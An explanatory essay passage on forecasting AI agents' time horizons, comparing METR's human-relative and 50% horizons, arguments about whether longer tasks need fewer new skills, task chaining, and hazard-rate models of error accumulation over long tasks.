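METR's human testers had a 50% time horizon of 98 minutes, compared with 137 minutes for GPT-5. The two success-rate curves crossed at a task length of about four and a half hours. Across all the models in the analysis, human-relative horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizons doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

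The post then compares how well the data fit an exponential and a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. It uses a standard statistical test that penalises the hyperbola for its extra parameter. The hyperbola gets 99% of the weight for human-relative horizons and 45% for METR's 50% horizons, where the data barely favour either curve. Both results come from the same AIs attempting the same tasks, so whether progress appears to be heading for infinity depends on which horizon the analyst calculates.

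The fitted hyperbola reached infinity on 2 September 2026. METR released its results for Claude Opus 4.5 before the post came out, and the calculation put that model's human-relative horizon at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The post warns against taking the 444 billion literally. At that length, both curves predict roughly one success in 200,000 attempts, and none of the human data come from tasks longer than a day. The number is so large because Claude's curve is almost exactly as steep as the human one. Each time task length doubles, the logarithm of the odds of success falls by 0.38 for the humans, 0.40 for Claude and 0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

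The table keeps the human curve and Claude's 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes fixed and changes only the steepness of Claude's curve.

| Steepness of the AI's curve | Success on 8-hour tasks | Success on 160-hour tasks | Human-relative horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 41% | 7% | 148 hours |
| 0.45 | 42% | 9% | 1,700 hours |
| 0.42 | 42% | 11% | 140,000 hours |
| 0.40 | 43% | 12% | 4 billion hours |
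| 0.38 | 43% | 13% | infinite |

The post's unrounded figures give 7.4 billion hours for Claude. From the top row to the bottom row, the AI's success rate on eight-hour tasks rises by two percentage points, and its human-relative horizon goes from less than a working month to infinity.

Measurement error alone could produce differences of this size. METR's confidence interval for Claude's 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the horizon were at the lower end and the steepness stayed the same, the curves would cross at about 14 hours. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) reports that correcting one setting in its curve fitting cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. An error of 20% matters little for a 50% horizon, but it can change the human-relative figure by many orders of magnitude when the curves are nearly parallel.

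An AI's curve can also become flatter because the AI gets worse at short tasks, which gives it a longer human-relative horizon. Claude's fitted curve starts slightly lower than those of earlier models, which means slightly less reliability on very short tasks.

The weakest part of the calculation is the human curve. METR paid its testers for up to eight hours per task, so Kwa and colleagues expected a human horizon of around eight hours, but they measured about an hour and a half. They think the pay scheme artificially lowered the result by encouraging people to guess quickly or give up and move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

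On METR's fitted curve, people complete 22% of 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people completed 50% but did no better on the shortest tasks, Claude's horizon would fall from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4 minutes. If they completed 80%, Claude's horizon would be about six minutes by the same calculation.

The projected dates move much less than this. The hyperbola reaches infinity on 28 December 2026 if people would complete half of the 16-hour tasks, and on 16 April 2027 if they would complete 80%. According to the post, this suggests that the projection is fairly stable, but much of the stability could come from assuming a hyperbola. A direct extrapolation of the steepness of the AIs' curves, which is very noisy, gives about 2029 even for METR's weak human baseline. The statistical case for the hyperbola also depends heavily on which models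 the analysis includes, and it leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The first of the projected dates has passed. Claude had nearly caught up with METR's human curve before then, but the post's author didn't claim that it was a human-level programmer. In November 2026, METR was still finding that AIs did worse than people at tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff thought none of the evaluations that AIs designed for them were useful, and the AIs were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

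METR has also tried its own human-relative measure, the expenditure horizon, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It is the budget above which a person achieves more improvement than an AI for the same money. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated that human progress there cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work.

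METR considers its estimate of the cost of the human work very uncertain, and the evidence comes from a single contest in which people had already found 78 record-setting improvements. But the contestants were volunteers trying to win, so they are a more demanding comparison than contractors who earned more by giving up early.

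## Whether longer tasks need fewer new skills

In the same comment, Kokotajlo also proposed a cause for shrinking doubling times. He reasoned that if an agent can do tasks only up to some length, it must lack a skill that longer tasks usually require and shorter ones don't. For example, keeping track of which parts of a job are finished hardly matters in a six-minute task but matters a lot in one that takes all day.

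Kokotajlo expects most of the skills that people have and AIs lack to start mattering at short task lengths. An hour of work requires many abilities that six minutes of work doesn't, but ten days of work requires few that one day doesn't, although both steps are tenfold. He thinks the number of new skills keeps shrinking as tasks get longer and reaches zero at around a few years. If so, an AI that learned skills at a steady rate would double its time horizon faster each time.

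### From skills to a growth curve

Let x be the logarithm of the horizon in hours, to base 2. A 16-hour horizon has x = 4, and each doubling adds 1. Let g(x) be the number of new skills per doubling at that length, and suppose the agent learns c skills a month. Then

dx/dt = c/g(x)

and the time it takes to get from x₀ to x₁ is

t = (1/c) × ∫ g(x) dx, taken from x₀ to x₁

The integral is the number of skills that lie between the two lengths. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in finite time only if the total number of skills left to learn, S, is finite, in which case it takes S/c months.

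Suppose an agent with a 16-hour horizon learns ten skills a month. The first doubling of its horizon takes 40 new skills, the second takes 36, and each later one takes 10% fewer than the last. The total is 40/(1 − 0.9), or 400 skills, so the horizon becomes infinite at month 40, following the same curve as in the earlier 40-month example. If the agent learns the same number of skills from each doubling of effective compute, this example is also the case d = 0.9.

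Now let g(x) = 180/x. The first doubling again takes about 40 skills, and each later one takes fewer than the last. But getting from x₀ to x takes 180 × ln(x/x₀) skills, which grows without limit as x does. The equation becomes dx/dt = x/18, so x = 4e^(t/18). The logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially, but the horizon is still finite on every date.

| Month | Skills learned | Horizon if each doubling takes 10% fewer skills | Horizon if g(x) = 180/x |
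|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 12.5 | 125 | 190 hours | 260 hours |
| 25 | 250 | 10,000 hours | 67,000 hours |
| 37.5 | 375 | 1.3 billion hours | 4.7 billion hours |
| 40 | 400 | infinite | 130 billion hours |

The agent whose horizon never becomes infinite is ahead from month 5 to month 38.

A finite number of skills doesn't guarantee any acceleration before the end, either. If each of ten doublings takes 40 new skills and tasks beyond that length require none, the total is again 400. The horizon doubles every four months until it reaches 16,384 hours, or about eight working years, and becomes infinite at month 40. At month 20 it is 512 hours, compared with about 1,530 under the 10% rule. So Kokotajlo needs to claim both that the skills run out and that, well before then, each doubling requires fewer new ones, at task lengths that matter for forecasts.

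The first is plausible in his version because he counts only skills that people have and AIs lack, and people have finitely many skills. An AI that learned them all would have an infinite horizon relative to humans, but not necessarily an infinite absolute horizon.

### Whether the skills thin out

Lifland has given a more specific reason to expect g to fall. In a project that lasts months, a worker splits the job into parts and works through them in turn, trying again or changing the plan when one fails. Large parts are handled the same way. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, which comes in many unrelated pieces, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would mostly take better planning and error correction. Because these skills carry over from one project to another, Lifland expects progress in them to be more sudden.

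In the extreme case, planning might be the only skill that an agent capable of week-long tasks lacks for tasks that take several years. Its time horizon would then stay at about a week until it learned to plan, and then jump to several years. This could just as easily produce a long plateau as an early acceleration.

Lifland and Jurkovic guessed in their forecast that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. Each step is five or six doublings in working hours, and 0.9^6 is 0.53, so the guess agrees with the 10% rule. titotal accepted the arithmetic but wanted an actual measure of difficulty to support it. Lifland and Jurkovic were unsure that the pattern would transfer from humans to AIs, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

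Lifland later estimated how hard each doubling would be before checking what his estimates implied for the formula. He expected doublings to become substantially easier somewhere between weeks and months, which made the 10% rule too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. He doesn't consider this strong evidence. His intuition was that a four-month project involves much more planning and error correction than a one-month project, and that the difference is smaller between four hours and one hour. This could equally suggest that long doublings are hard, and it supports his conclusion only if AIs improve at planning quickly.

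*A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, an essay by the software engineer Steve Newman on Second Thoughts, disputes the idea that longer tasks eventually stop requiring new skills. Newman helped build Writely, which became Google Docs, in about one person-year. Three people could keep the whole system in mind and fix problems as they came up. He later led Scalyr, a system for analysing records from large web applications, which took roughly 100 person-years. There he had to look through a month of faults and find one change that would prevent a whole category of them. He thinks his younger self could never have done this, and that the habits that worked for Writely would often have got in the way.

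On Kokotajlo's plot, these skills would fall well beyond one working year, where he expects very few. But two projects by one engineer aren't enough to establish how many there are. Scalyr also had dozens of engineers, so some of what Newman learned was about running a team, and a single worker on a long project might not need those skills.

### Skills that come in degrees

An agent rarely lacks a skill entirely. One commenter suggested to Kokotajlo that AIs might improve on many skills from 50% of human level to 60%, then 70%, and on to 200% or 300%. Kokotajlo agreed that this was the default case, but thought it complicated the argument without changing the conclusion.

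The formula still works if g(x) measures how much improvement each doubling requires rather than how many new skills. But under that definition, the intuition that there are few new skills between one day and ten is much weaker, because ten days of work might require no new skill but much more of an existing one. If every doubling requires the same improvement in planning, g is constant and growth is exponential, even though no new skills are needed.

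g could even rise. To stay coherent for twice as long, an agent needs either twice the working memory or a more abstract way to represent its work. Many people find one level of abstraction in mathematics easy, the next a struggle, and the one after that out of reach. If each doubling requires another level of abstraction, and each level is harder to reach than the last, then the doublings also get harder. People who get stuck may have run out of time to learn, but an AI could get stuck for the same reason, because its training is also finite.

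Hilton, in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, uses a toy model in which long tasks are hard without requiring any special long-task skills. A task consists of n subtasks, whose difficulties are random draws from a fixed distribution. The AI's ability is the highest of m draws from the same distribution, and it succeeds if that beats the hardest subtask. Since the highest of all m + n draws is equally likely to be any of them, the chance of success is

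m/(m + n) = 1/(1 + n/m)

If the number of subtasks is proportional to human time, this is METR's curve with b = 1. Longer tasks are harder because they are more likely to contain something very difficult. Doubling the horizon means doubling m, however long the horizon already is.

The model also shows why "the gap in difficulty" between two lengths can mislead. If difficulties are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the hardest subtask averages 0.91 in a task with ten subtasks, 0.990 in one with 100 and 0.999 in one with 1,000. Because the gaps shrink so rapidly, an AI whose ability rose steadily on this scale would soon reach 1 and be able to do everything. But if m doubles at regular intervals, the same AI's horizon grows exponentially. So even if long tasks are only slightly harder than medium ones, predicting when AIs will manage them requires knowing how fast AIs cover that last bit of difficulty.

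Hilton thinks a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons should get at most a small weight, such as 5%. That judgement is about fitting the measurements, and m could still start to grow faster under the toy model.

### Whether later skills take longer to learn

Even if the number of new skills needed per doubling, g, falls as tasks get longer, doublings speed up only if the learning rate, c, doesn't fall as fast. If c also depends on task length, the time to reach an unlimited horizon is the integral of g(x)/c(x). If each doubling needs 10% fewer new skills than the last but learning is also 10% slower, every doubling takes the same time.

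If each doubling of the time horizon requires 10% fewer new skills than the one before, then after ten doublings, from 16 hours to about eight working years, a doubling requires 35% as many new skills as it did at the start. This reduction would be offset if each skill took 2.9 times as long to learn, which is a small increase given that each attempt at a task would involve 1,024 times as much work.

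titotal's objection is about training data. An amateur might get through a one-week job by following tutorials and copying code, but a one-year job takes someone with years of experience, and far fewer examples of such work exist. Another commenter argued that long-task data become exponentially scarcer while each example takes up more of the model's context, so the processing required could grow faster than the computing power available. Dwarkesh, in *Ryan Greenblatt*, an interview about AIs that improve themselves, says that data from human experts underlie most AI progress today and could become a significant bottleneck.

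People also get little practice at long tasks. A career has room for at most about 40 year-long projects, yet many people manage their first one tolerably well, presumably because they've learned from shorter work. If AIs can do the same, they won't need many year-long examples, and training on tasks of a few days may be enough. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well AIs generalise from short tasks to long ones. Lifland's argument depends on planning skills transferring well, while titotal doubts that they do in models that need huge amounts of data.

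Kokotajlo didn't predict that c would stay constant. He also listed two influences outside the skill argument: computing power and data will become too expensive to keep growing as fast, which will slow learning, and AIs will speed up AI research.

### Chaining weeks into a year

Another argument is that AI agents could complete longer tasks without learning new skills. If an agent can do a week of work, a manager agent could divide a year-long project into weeks and give each week's work to a fresh copy of the agent. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that once agents reach some horizon of T hours, a manager agent should be able to split a project of any length into T-hour pieces. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that eight hours would be enough for most tasks.

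In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra argues that longer tasks are easier to divide. Two people can't usefully share debugging one failing test. A simple browser game takes about eight hours, and one person would probably finish it fastest because its parts keep affecting each other. A month-long project benefits from a design document and separate tickets, and a project of several years almost always has milestones and a team. If most large software projects are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks, agents that consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size.

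Cotra thinks splitting long projects into smaller pieces probably won't fully work. Dividing a six-month project so that no worker needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

As her example suggests, an agent can chain its way through an L-hour project only if it does each piece reliably enough and its horizon is at least p(L), the length of the longest piece that can't be divided further. The work of dividing the project counts as a piece.

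- If p(L) never exceeds 80 hours, an agent that reaches 80 hours can do projects of any length.
- If p(L) is always L/3, as in Cotra's example when the two-month task can't be divided, chaining triples the length of project the agent can do. This saves about 1.6 doublings and leaves the growth exponential.
- If p(L) is the square root of L, an 80-hour agent can do 6,400-hour projects, and the length of project doubles twice as fast as the horizon. It still never becomes infinite unless the horizon does.

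So although longer projects are easier to divide, an agent needs more than that to reach an unlimited time horizon. Either the part that can't be divided has to stop growing altogether as projects get longer, or the agent's horizon on single pieces has to become infinite in some other way.

Newman objects that the parts of a project aren't independent. An engineer who finishes one part understands the problem slightly better and may have found a handy way to test the code. Twenty small hints from different parts may lead the engineer to rethink the whole approach. If a separate agent does each part and then discards its memory, none of this knowledge accumulates.

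Cotra would reply that agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they can keep far more detailed records than any human team, and they can read long records quickly. This should recover a lot of what Newman describes. But an agent can write down only what it notices, and a small hint may not seem worth recording until the agent has seen the other nineteen.

Agents have already done some large, very precisely specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler. People working in turn, each for only a few days, might also have managed these jobs by fixing one failing test at a time. Success on such jobs is good evidence that agents can chain short tasks together when a project divides easily, but weak evidence that they have the skills for months of connected work.

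Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Cotra's at METR, has proposed measuring a task by how long it would take a large team instead of one person. The two measures have been similar for tasks of up to about 20 hours. They could diverge quickly for longer tasks, and Cotra notes that horizons measured in one person's time should then grow superexponentially. As in the chess example, this could happen even if the AIs' underlying ability improved at a steady rate.

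### Work trials and real weeks

Employers often give applicants a week-long trial for a job that will last years, because people who are good at a week of the work tend to be good at months of it. That seems to support Kokotajlo's view, since the longer job apparently requires few skills that the trial didn't test.

But AIs have passed many work trials for jobs they couldn't do. They also do very well on short IQ tests, which are related to career success in people, without being correspondingly useful at work. A work trial doesn't need to test whether applicants can remember last month or improve with practice, because practically every human applicant can. An AI may lack those abilities. Someone who judges from experience with people that year-long tasks need few skills beyond those needed for week-long ones could therefore miss the skills an AI still has to learn.

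One forecaster objects that METR's day-long tasks are more like work trials than a day at work. An agent that completes week-long test tasks may still fail at a real week of work, and its measured horizon could be several months by the time it can do one. The forecaster still finds it plausible that horizons will grow superexponentially within five years, because an AI that can do weeks of real work might need only slight modifications to do years of it. The acceleration would then start at a longer measured horizon than the chaining argument suggests.

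Proponents can also argue that already knowing a project matters less as tasks get longer. A newcomer may spend all of an hour-long task finding the right file, but can spend the first week of a month-long task learning the code. One guess is that an engineer who already knows a complicated compiler would do a month-long job on it only two to four times faster than a newcomer, or no faster at all. The gap was much wider on METR's short internal issues. If the guess is right, the difference between test tasks and real work should shrink as tasks get longer, at least where the code and documents contain what the newcomer needs to know.

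### AI research as a special case

AI research may divide into short pieces more easily than other work. Herbie Bradley wrote in a comment on Second Thoughts that, in his experience, the average language model project lasts three to four months, and even major ones rarely take more than nine. He thought exceptions such as GPT-4 took a little longer but were also very easy to divide into pieces. He expected that by 2028 AIs would be able to automate a medium-sized project that a lab would now give to two or three researchers for three to six months.

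That is about 1,000 to 3,000 hours of human work. Newman thinks software engineering won't be fully automated until AIs can lead projects of at least 100 person-years, or 200,000 hours, which is six to eight doublings more. If both are right, AIs could automate much of AI research long before software engineering in general. Horizons might also grow superexponentially inside AI companies but more slowly elsewhere, and faster research could then speed up progress in every other field.

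Even short projects may require skills built up over longer periods. A researcher brings judgement from earlier projects to each new one, including a sense of which experiments are worth the computing time. Newman quotes Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, as saying that around the launch of ChatGPT, the later stages of training a leading model consisted of two or three distinct steps that one or two people could manage. Now whole teams combine many intermediate versions into a few models a year, and Lambert spends much of his time predicting what will go wrong next and finding people to fix it.

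## How errors accumulate over a long task

An agent could have every skill a task requires and still fail, because each step carries a small chance of a fatal mistake and longer tasks have more steps. Kokotajlo instead attributes agents' failures at long tasks to a lack of skills. If fatal mistakes are what limit agents, learning every skill won't give them unlimited horizons unless the mistakes also stop, or nearly stop.

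### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest version of this idea. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, took it from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. The hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error in the next unit of a task, given none so far. If it is the same throughout, an agent with a 50% horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability

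S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life, measured in human working time.

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so it can't do a two-day task at the same success rate by doing two one-day tasks in a row. The chance of success depends only on the total length of the work, so it is the same whether an hour of work is counted as one task or as six ten-minute tasks.

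The horizon at any success rate p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is 1/69 as long, and the 99.9% horizon is 1/693 as long. An agent's 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after its 50% horizon does, or about three and a half years later at the seven-month doubling time in METR's 2025 data.

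Ord fitted this curve to METR's results for six agents and judged that it matched them about as well overall as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. But it already seemed to fall too steeply for long tasks and too gently for short ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes under a constant hazard. METR measured 15 minutes, a difference within the margin of error. The difference was much larger for METR's human testers, who had a 50% success rate at about an hour and a half. A constant hazard therefore implies a 0.4% success rate at 12 hours. (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) The testers still succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours.

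Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested the idea on different tasks, using 50 mathematical problems from the website Project Euler that people solve partly by writing programs. They measured each problem's length by the average time of its five fastest human solvers and sorted the problems into six groups by length. They then checked whether the logarithm of an AI's success rate fell in a straight line as length increased, as it does under a constant hazard. In the median case, the line accounted for 92% of the variation between the groups. The half-lives ranged from about seven minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro to four hours for GPT-5.4.

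These are good fits, but each uses at most six points, and Holmes and Schmitt had to drop any group in which an AI solved nothing. The fit was also much worse for some models, such as GPT-5.1, at 47%. A more basic problem is that Project Euler problems usually depend on finding one mathematical idea, after which there is little work left to get wrong. If success falls exponentially even on problems like these, an exponential curve on METR's tasks is weak evidence that agents fail there by accumulating small errors.

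### The error rate per step

Suppose a task consists of n steps, the agent makes a fatal error on each with probability e, and errors on different steps are independent. The agent succeeds with probability (1 − e)^n. Setting this equal to one half and solving for n gives the 50% horizon in steps:

n = ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69/e

The horizon is 69 steps at a 1% error rate and 693 steps at 0.1%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon, which is infinite only if the rate is exactly zero.

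*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation and points out that tiny gains in accuracy can greatly increase the length of task an agent can do. An agent that improves from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step looks almost unchanged on a test of single steps, but it can do tasks twice as long. The derivation assumes that accuracy stays constant during a task and that the agent never corrects itself. In the paper's experiments, which dropped both assumptions, error rates often rose as a task went on.

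Whether the horizon becomes infinite in finite time depends on how the error rate e falls. The table gives the 50% horizon, in steps, for three hypothetical agents that start with an error rate of 1%. The first halves its error rate every four months. The second cuts its rate by 0.05 percentage points every month. The third improves like the first, except that a tenth of its original errors never go away.

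| Month | Error rate halves every 4 months | Error rate falls by 0.05 points a month | Error rate falls towards 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| 8 | 277 | 115 | 213 |
| 16 | 1,109 | 346 | 443 |
| 19 | 1,865 | 1,386 | 519 |
| 20 | 2,218 | infinite | 541 |
| 40 | 71,000 | infinite | 687 |

The second agent has a shorter time horizon than the first until the last month, when its few remaining errors disappear. If the time horizon is proportional to 1/e, where e is the error rate, it can therefore become unlimited in finite time, but only if the error rate reaches zero by a particular date.

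There is some reason to expect the first pattern. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether cheap AI models will catch up with expensive ones, notes that error rates typically fall as a power of training compute. The error rate e is then proportional to C^(−α), where C is compute and α is a positive constant. The horizon is proportional to 1/e, and therefore to C^α. If compute grows exponentially, so does the horizon, and its doubling time is the doubling time of compute divided by α.

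The doubling difficulty factor here is d = 1, because every doubling of the horizon takes 1/α doublings of compute, however long the horizon already is. Based on how quickly language models get better at predicting text, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute, or six and a half doublings. If effective compute doubled every two months, as in the earlier examples, the horizon would double only every 13 months, much slower than METR measured. The exponent for fatal errors in an agent's work may well differ from the one for predicting text, since developers also train agents directly on tasks.

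The exponent α can also change. Fogelson and colleagues cite research in which better algorithms raised the exponent, so that each increase in compute reduced errors by more than before. If α rises steadily while compute grows exponentially, the logarithm of the horizon grows roughly with the square of time. The horizon then grows superexponentially, but it stays finite on every date because α and compute stay finite.

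### The condition for an unlimited horizon

Agents don't have to be flawless to have an unlimited horizon if the hazard rate can fall during a task. Let λ(u) be the hazard rate at point u, and let Λ(t) be the total hazard up to t, which is the integral of λ(u) from 0 to t. The chance of success is then

S(t) = e^(−Λ(t))

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. This is at least one half exactly when Λ(t) is at most ln 2, or about 0.693. The 50% horizon is therefore unlimited if and only if the hazard summed over unlimited length stays at or below ln 2. An unlimited 80% horizon requires a total of at most 0.223, and an unlimited 99% horizon a total of at most 0.01.

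As with the doubling times earlier, the hourly hazards must shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, and here the sum must also be small. Suppose an agent's hazard is 0.2 in the first hour, which is an 18% chance of failure. The table shows what happens under four rules for later hours.

| Hazard after the first hour | Total hazard over unlimited length | Success on extremely long tasks | 50% horizon |
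|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.2 | infinite | approaches 0 | 3.5 hours |
| 0.2/n in hour n | infinite | approaches 0 | about 18 hours |
| 72% of the hour before | 0.714 | 49% | about 11 hours |
| 70% of the hour before | 0.667 | 51% | infinite |

In the second row, the hazard in hour 1,000 is only 0.0002, but the total hazard grows without limit because it is a multiple of the earlier series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. The agents in the last two rows are almost identical. A small improvement takes the horizon from 11 hours to infinity but raises success on year-long tasks by only two percentage points.

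Neither of the curves that researchers usually fit to horizon data can meet the condition. In METR's formula, which statisticians call log-logistic, the total hazard is ln(1 + (t/h)^b). On long tasks its hazard rate is close to b/t, so it behaves like the second row. The other common choice, the Weibull curve, is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The Weibull curve's total hazard is ln 2 × (t/h)^k, where t is the task's length and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The hazard is constant when k = 1, falls as a task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. For any positive k, the total hazard grows without limit as tasks get longer, so the chance of success falls toward zero. An analyst who fits a Weibull or constant-hazard curve has therefore assumed a finite horizon before looking at the data, even if the fit shows a declining hazard.

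An agent's hazard rate can be positive at every moment and still add up to a small total, as in the last row of the table, so some randomness doesn't by itself rule out an infinite horizon. Sceptics argue that it does, because any system with some randomness must eventually make a fatal mistake. They are right if the hazard rate never falls below some positive level. With a floor of one fatal error per 1,000 hours of human work, the 50% horizon can't exceed 693 hours. To keep the total hazard small, an agent would have to become ever more reliable as a task went on, for example by checking its work more and more thoroughly.

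A floor on the error rate may not matter in practice. At one fatal error per million hours, the time horizon would be limited to 693,000 hours, or more than eight 40-year careers.

### Ord's change of mind

In early 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for METR's human testers. Agents that survive the early part of a task therefore appear to become less likely to fail, and the effect appears to be stronger in people.

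This convinced Ord, the main proponent of a constant hazard rate, that he had been wrong. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he acknowledges that a formula with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well, but he was persuaded because every model had a k significantly below 1. He puts the typical value for AI agents at about 0.6.

The next table applies these values to the invented agent from earlier, with a 50% horizon of four hours.

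| Human time for the task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.37 | METR's formula, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 88% | 78% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 74% | 66% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% | 20% |
| 64 hours | 0.002% | 2.6% | 14% | 6% |
| *99% horizon* | *3.5 minutes* | *12 seconds* | *0.2 seconds* | *2.4 minutes* |

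For a given 50% horizon, an agent with a lower k does better on tasks longer than that horizon and worse on shorter ones. So if a person and an AI had the same 50% horizon, the person, with the lower k, would do better on very long tasks but be less reliable on short ones.

Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's formula fit the data about equally well, with METR's fitting slightly better. The two agree closely in the middle, where most of the data are, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's formula gives. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, and concludes that nobody really knows how long agents' 99% horizons are.

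In Hamilton's fits, k hardly changed from older models to newer ones, though one might expect it to fall as AIs improve if people have a lower k than AIs. Progress came almost entirely from the other parameter, which scales the hazard by the same factor throughout a task. Claude Opus 4.5 also had a k much like that of other AIs. This puzzles Ord, who had been sure its k would differ because the model combined an impressive 50% horizon with an ordinary 80% one. He thinks the result may be due to noise.

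If k is constant, the shape of the curve hardly matters for forecasting the 50% horizon. If the scale of the hazard falls exponentially, the horizon grows exponentially, whether k is 1 or 0.6.

### How a mix of tasks imitates a declining hazard

METR compares success on one-hour tasks with success on different tasks that take two hours. It doesn't measure how likely an agent that survives the first hour of a task is to survive the second. A curve fitted to such data can appear to show a declining hazard even if the hazard doesn't decline within any individual task.

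Suppose an agent's hazard is constant within each task, but its half-life is one hour on the harder half of tasks and 16 hours on the easier half. It nearly always completes very short tasks of either kind. At eight hours, it completes 71% of the easier tasks and 0.4% of the harder ones, or 36% overall. Lengthening tasks from near zero to one hour reduces its overall success rate by 27% in relative terms, while lengthening them from eight hours to nine reduces it by only 4.5%, because almost all its remaining successes are on easier tasks. An analyst who saw only the overall success rates would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works through a task.

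Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao 2026) shows that any curve of METR's form with b at or below 1 could come from a mix of tasks that each have a constant hazard. If every task has a Weibull hazard with the same shape k, and tasks differ in the level of that hazard, METR's curve can arise from any k at or above b. Likewise, a fitted Weibull curve can arise from any k at or above its fitted shape, so Hamilton's 0.6 is only a lower limit on the shape within a task. When Zhao simulated tasks of mixed difficulty with a constant hazard (k = 1), the fitted shape was 0.53.

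Running an agent on the same task several times provides the missing information. In the example, the agent completes 84% of its runs on the easier kind of four-hour task and 6% on the harder kind, or 45% overall. Two runs on the same task both succeed 71% of the time on the easier kind and 0.4% on the harder kind, or 36% overall, which is exactly the success rate for a single run on eight-hour tasks. If all four-hour tasks were equally difficult, both runs would succeed only 20% of the time, which is 45% squared.

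The match isn't a coincidence. Under a constant hazard, two runs of a four-hour task carry the same total hazard as one run of an eight-hour task of the same kind. For a task with danger level Z and shape k, the chance that two runs both succeed is

(e^(−Z·t^k))² = e^(−2Z·t^k) = e^(−Z·(2^(1/k)·t)^k)

which is the chance that one run succeeds at 2^(1/k) times the length. This holds for every Z, so it also holds for the average over any mix. An analyst can therefore plot how often two runs both succeed against task length, plot how often one run succeeds, and measure how far apart the curves are. If the same success rate occurs at twice the length for single runs, the hazard within tasks is constant. A factor above 2 means a declining hazard, and a factor below 2 a rising one.

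Zhao applied this to the two public releases of METR's data, which contain tens of thousands of runs. The factor was not clearly above 2 for any model, so there was no good evidence of declining hazards. For the five leading models in the older release, it was clearly below 2, with estimates between about 1.2 and 1.35. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, found a similar pattern. The task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, whereas under a constant hazard it would be four times shorter.

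Results from the newer release are less clear. With every pair of runs included, nine of its ten leading models had estimates clearly below 2. When Zhao kept only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people, rather than by asking experts to judge it, none of the ten were clearly below 2. The typical estimate also moved closer to 2, so the smaller number of tasks doesn't fully explain the change.

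Reading the factor as a measure of how the hazard changes within a task requires several assumptions:

- Runs on the same task fail independently, apart from the task's own difficulty. If a server fault ruins all the runs an analyst launches together, they will agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the hazard, and the factor will be too low. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches. All five leading models in the older release were still below 2, as were three of the five in the newer release that had enough data.
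- The mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. If long tasks are also more difficult per hour, the method can't tell this apart from a hazard that rises during a task.
- METR's formula is the right shape for the curve of single runs. When Zhao used a more flexible curve, the results were too uncertain to favour any answer.
- A two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a longer task. METR's data can't test this, because no task appears in them at more than one length.

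The second and fourth assumptions seem the least likely to hold. For GPT-5 in the older release, the best estimate implies that doubling a task's length multiplies its total hazard by about ten. It's hard to see how the second hour of a task could carry nine times the hazard of the first, even if early mistakes cause later ones. A more natural explanation is that two-hour tasks often require abilities that one-hour tasks don't, which GPT-5 either has or lacks. If an agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest, both of two runs succeed as often as a single run does, and the factor is 1.

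### Long tasks and hard tasks

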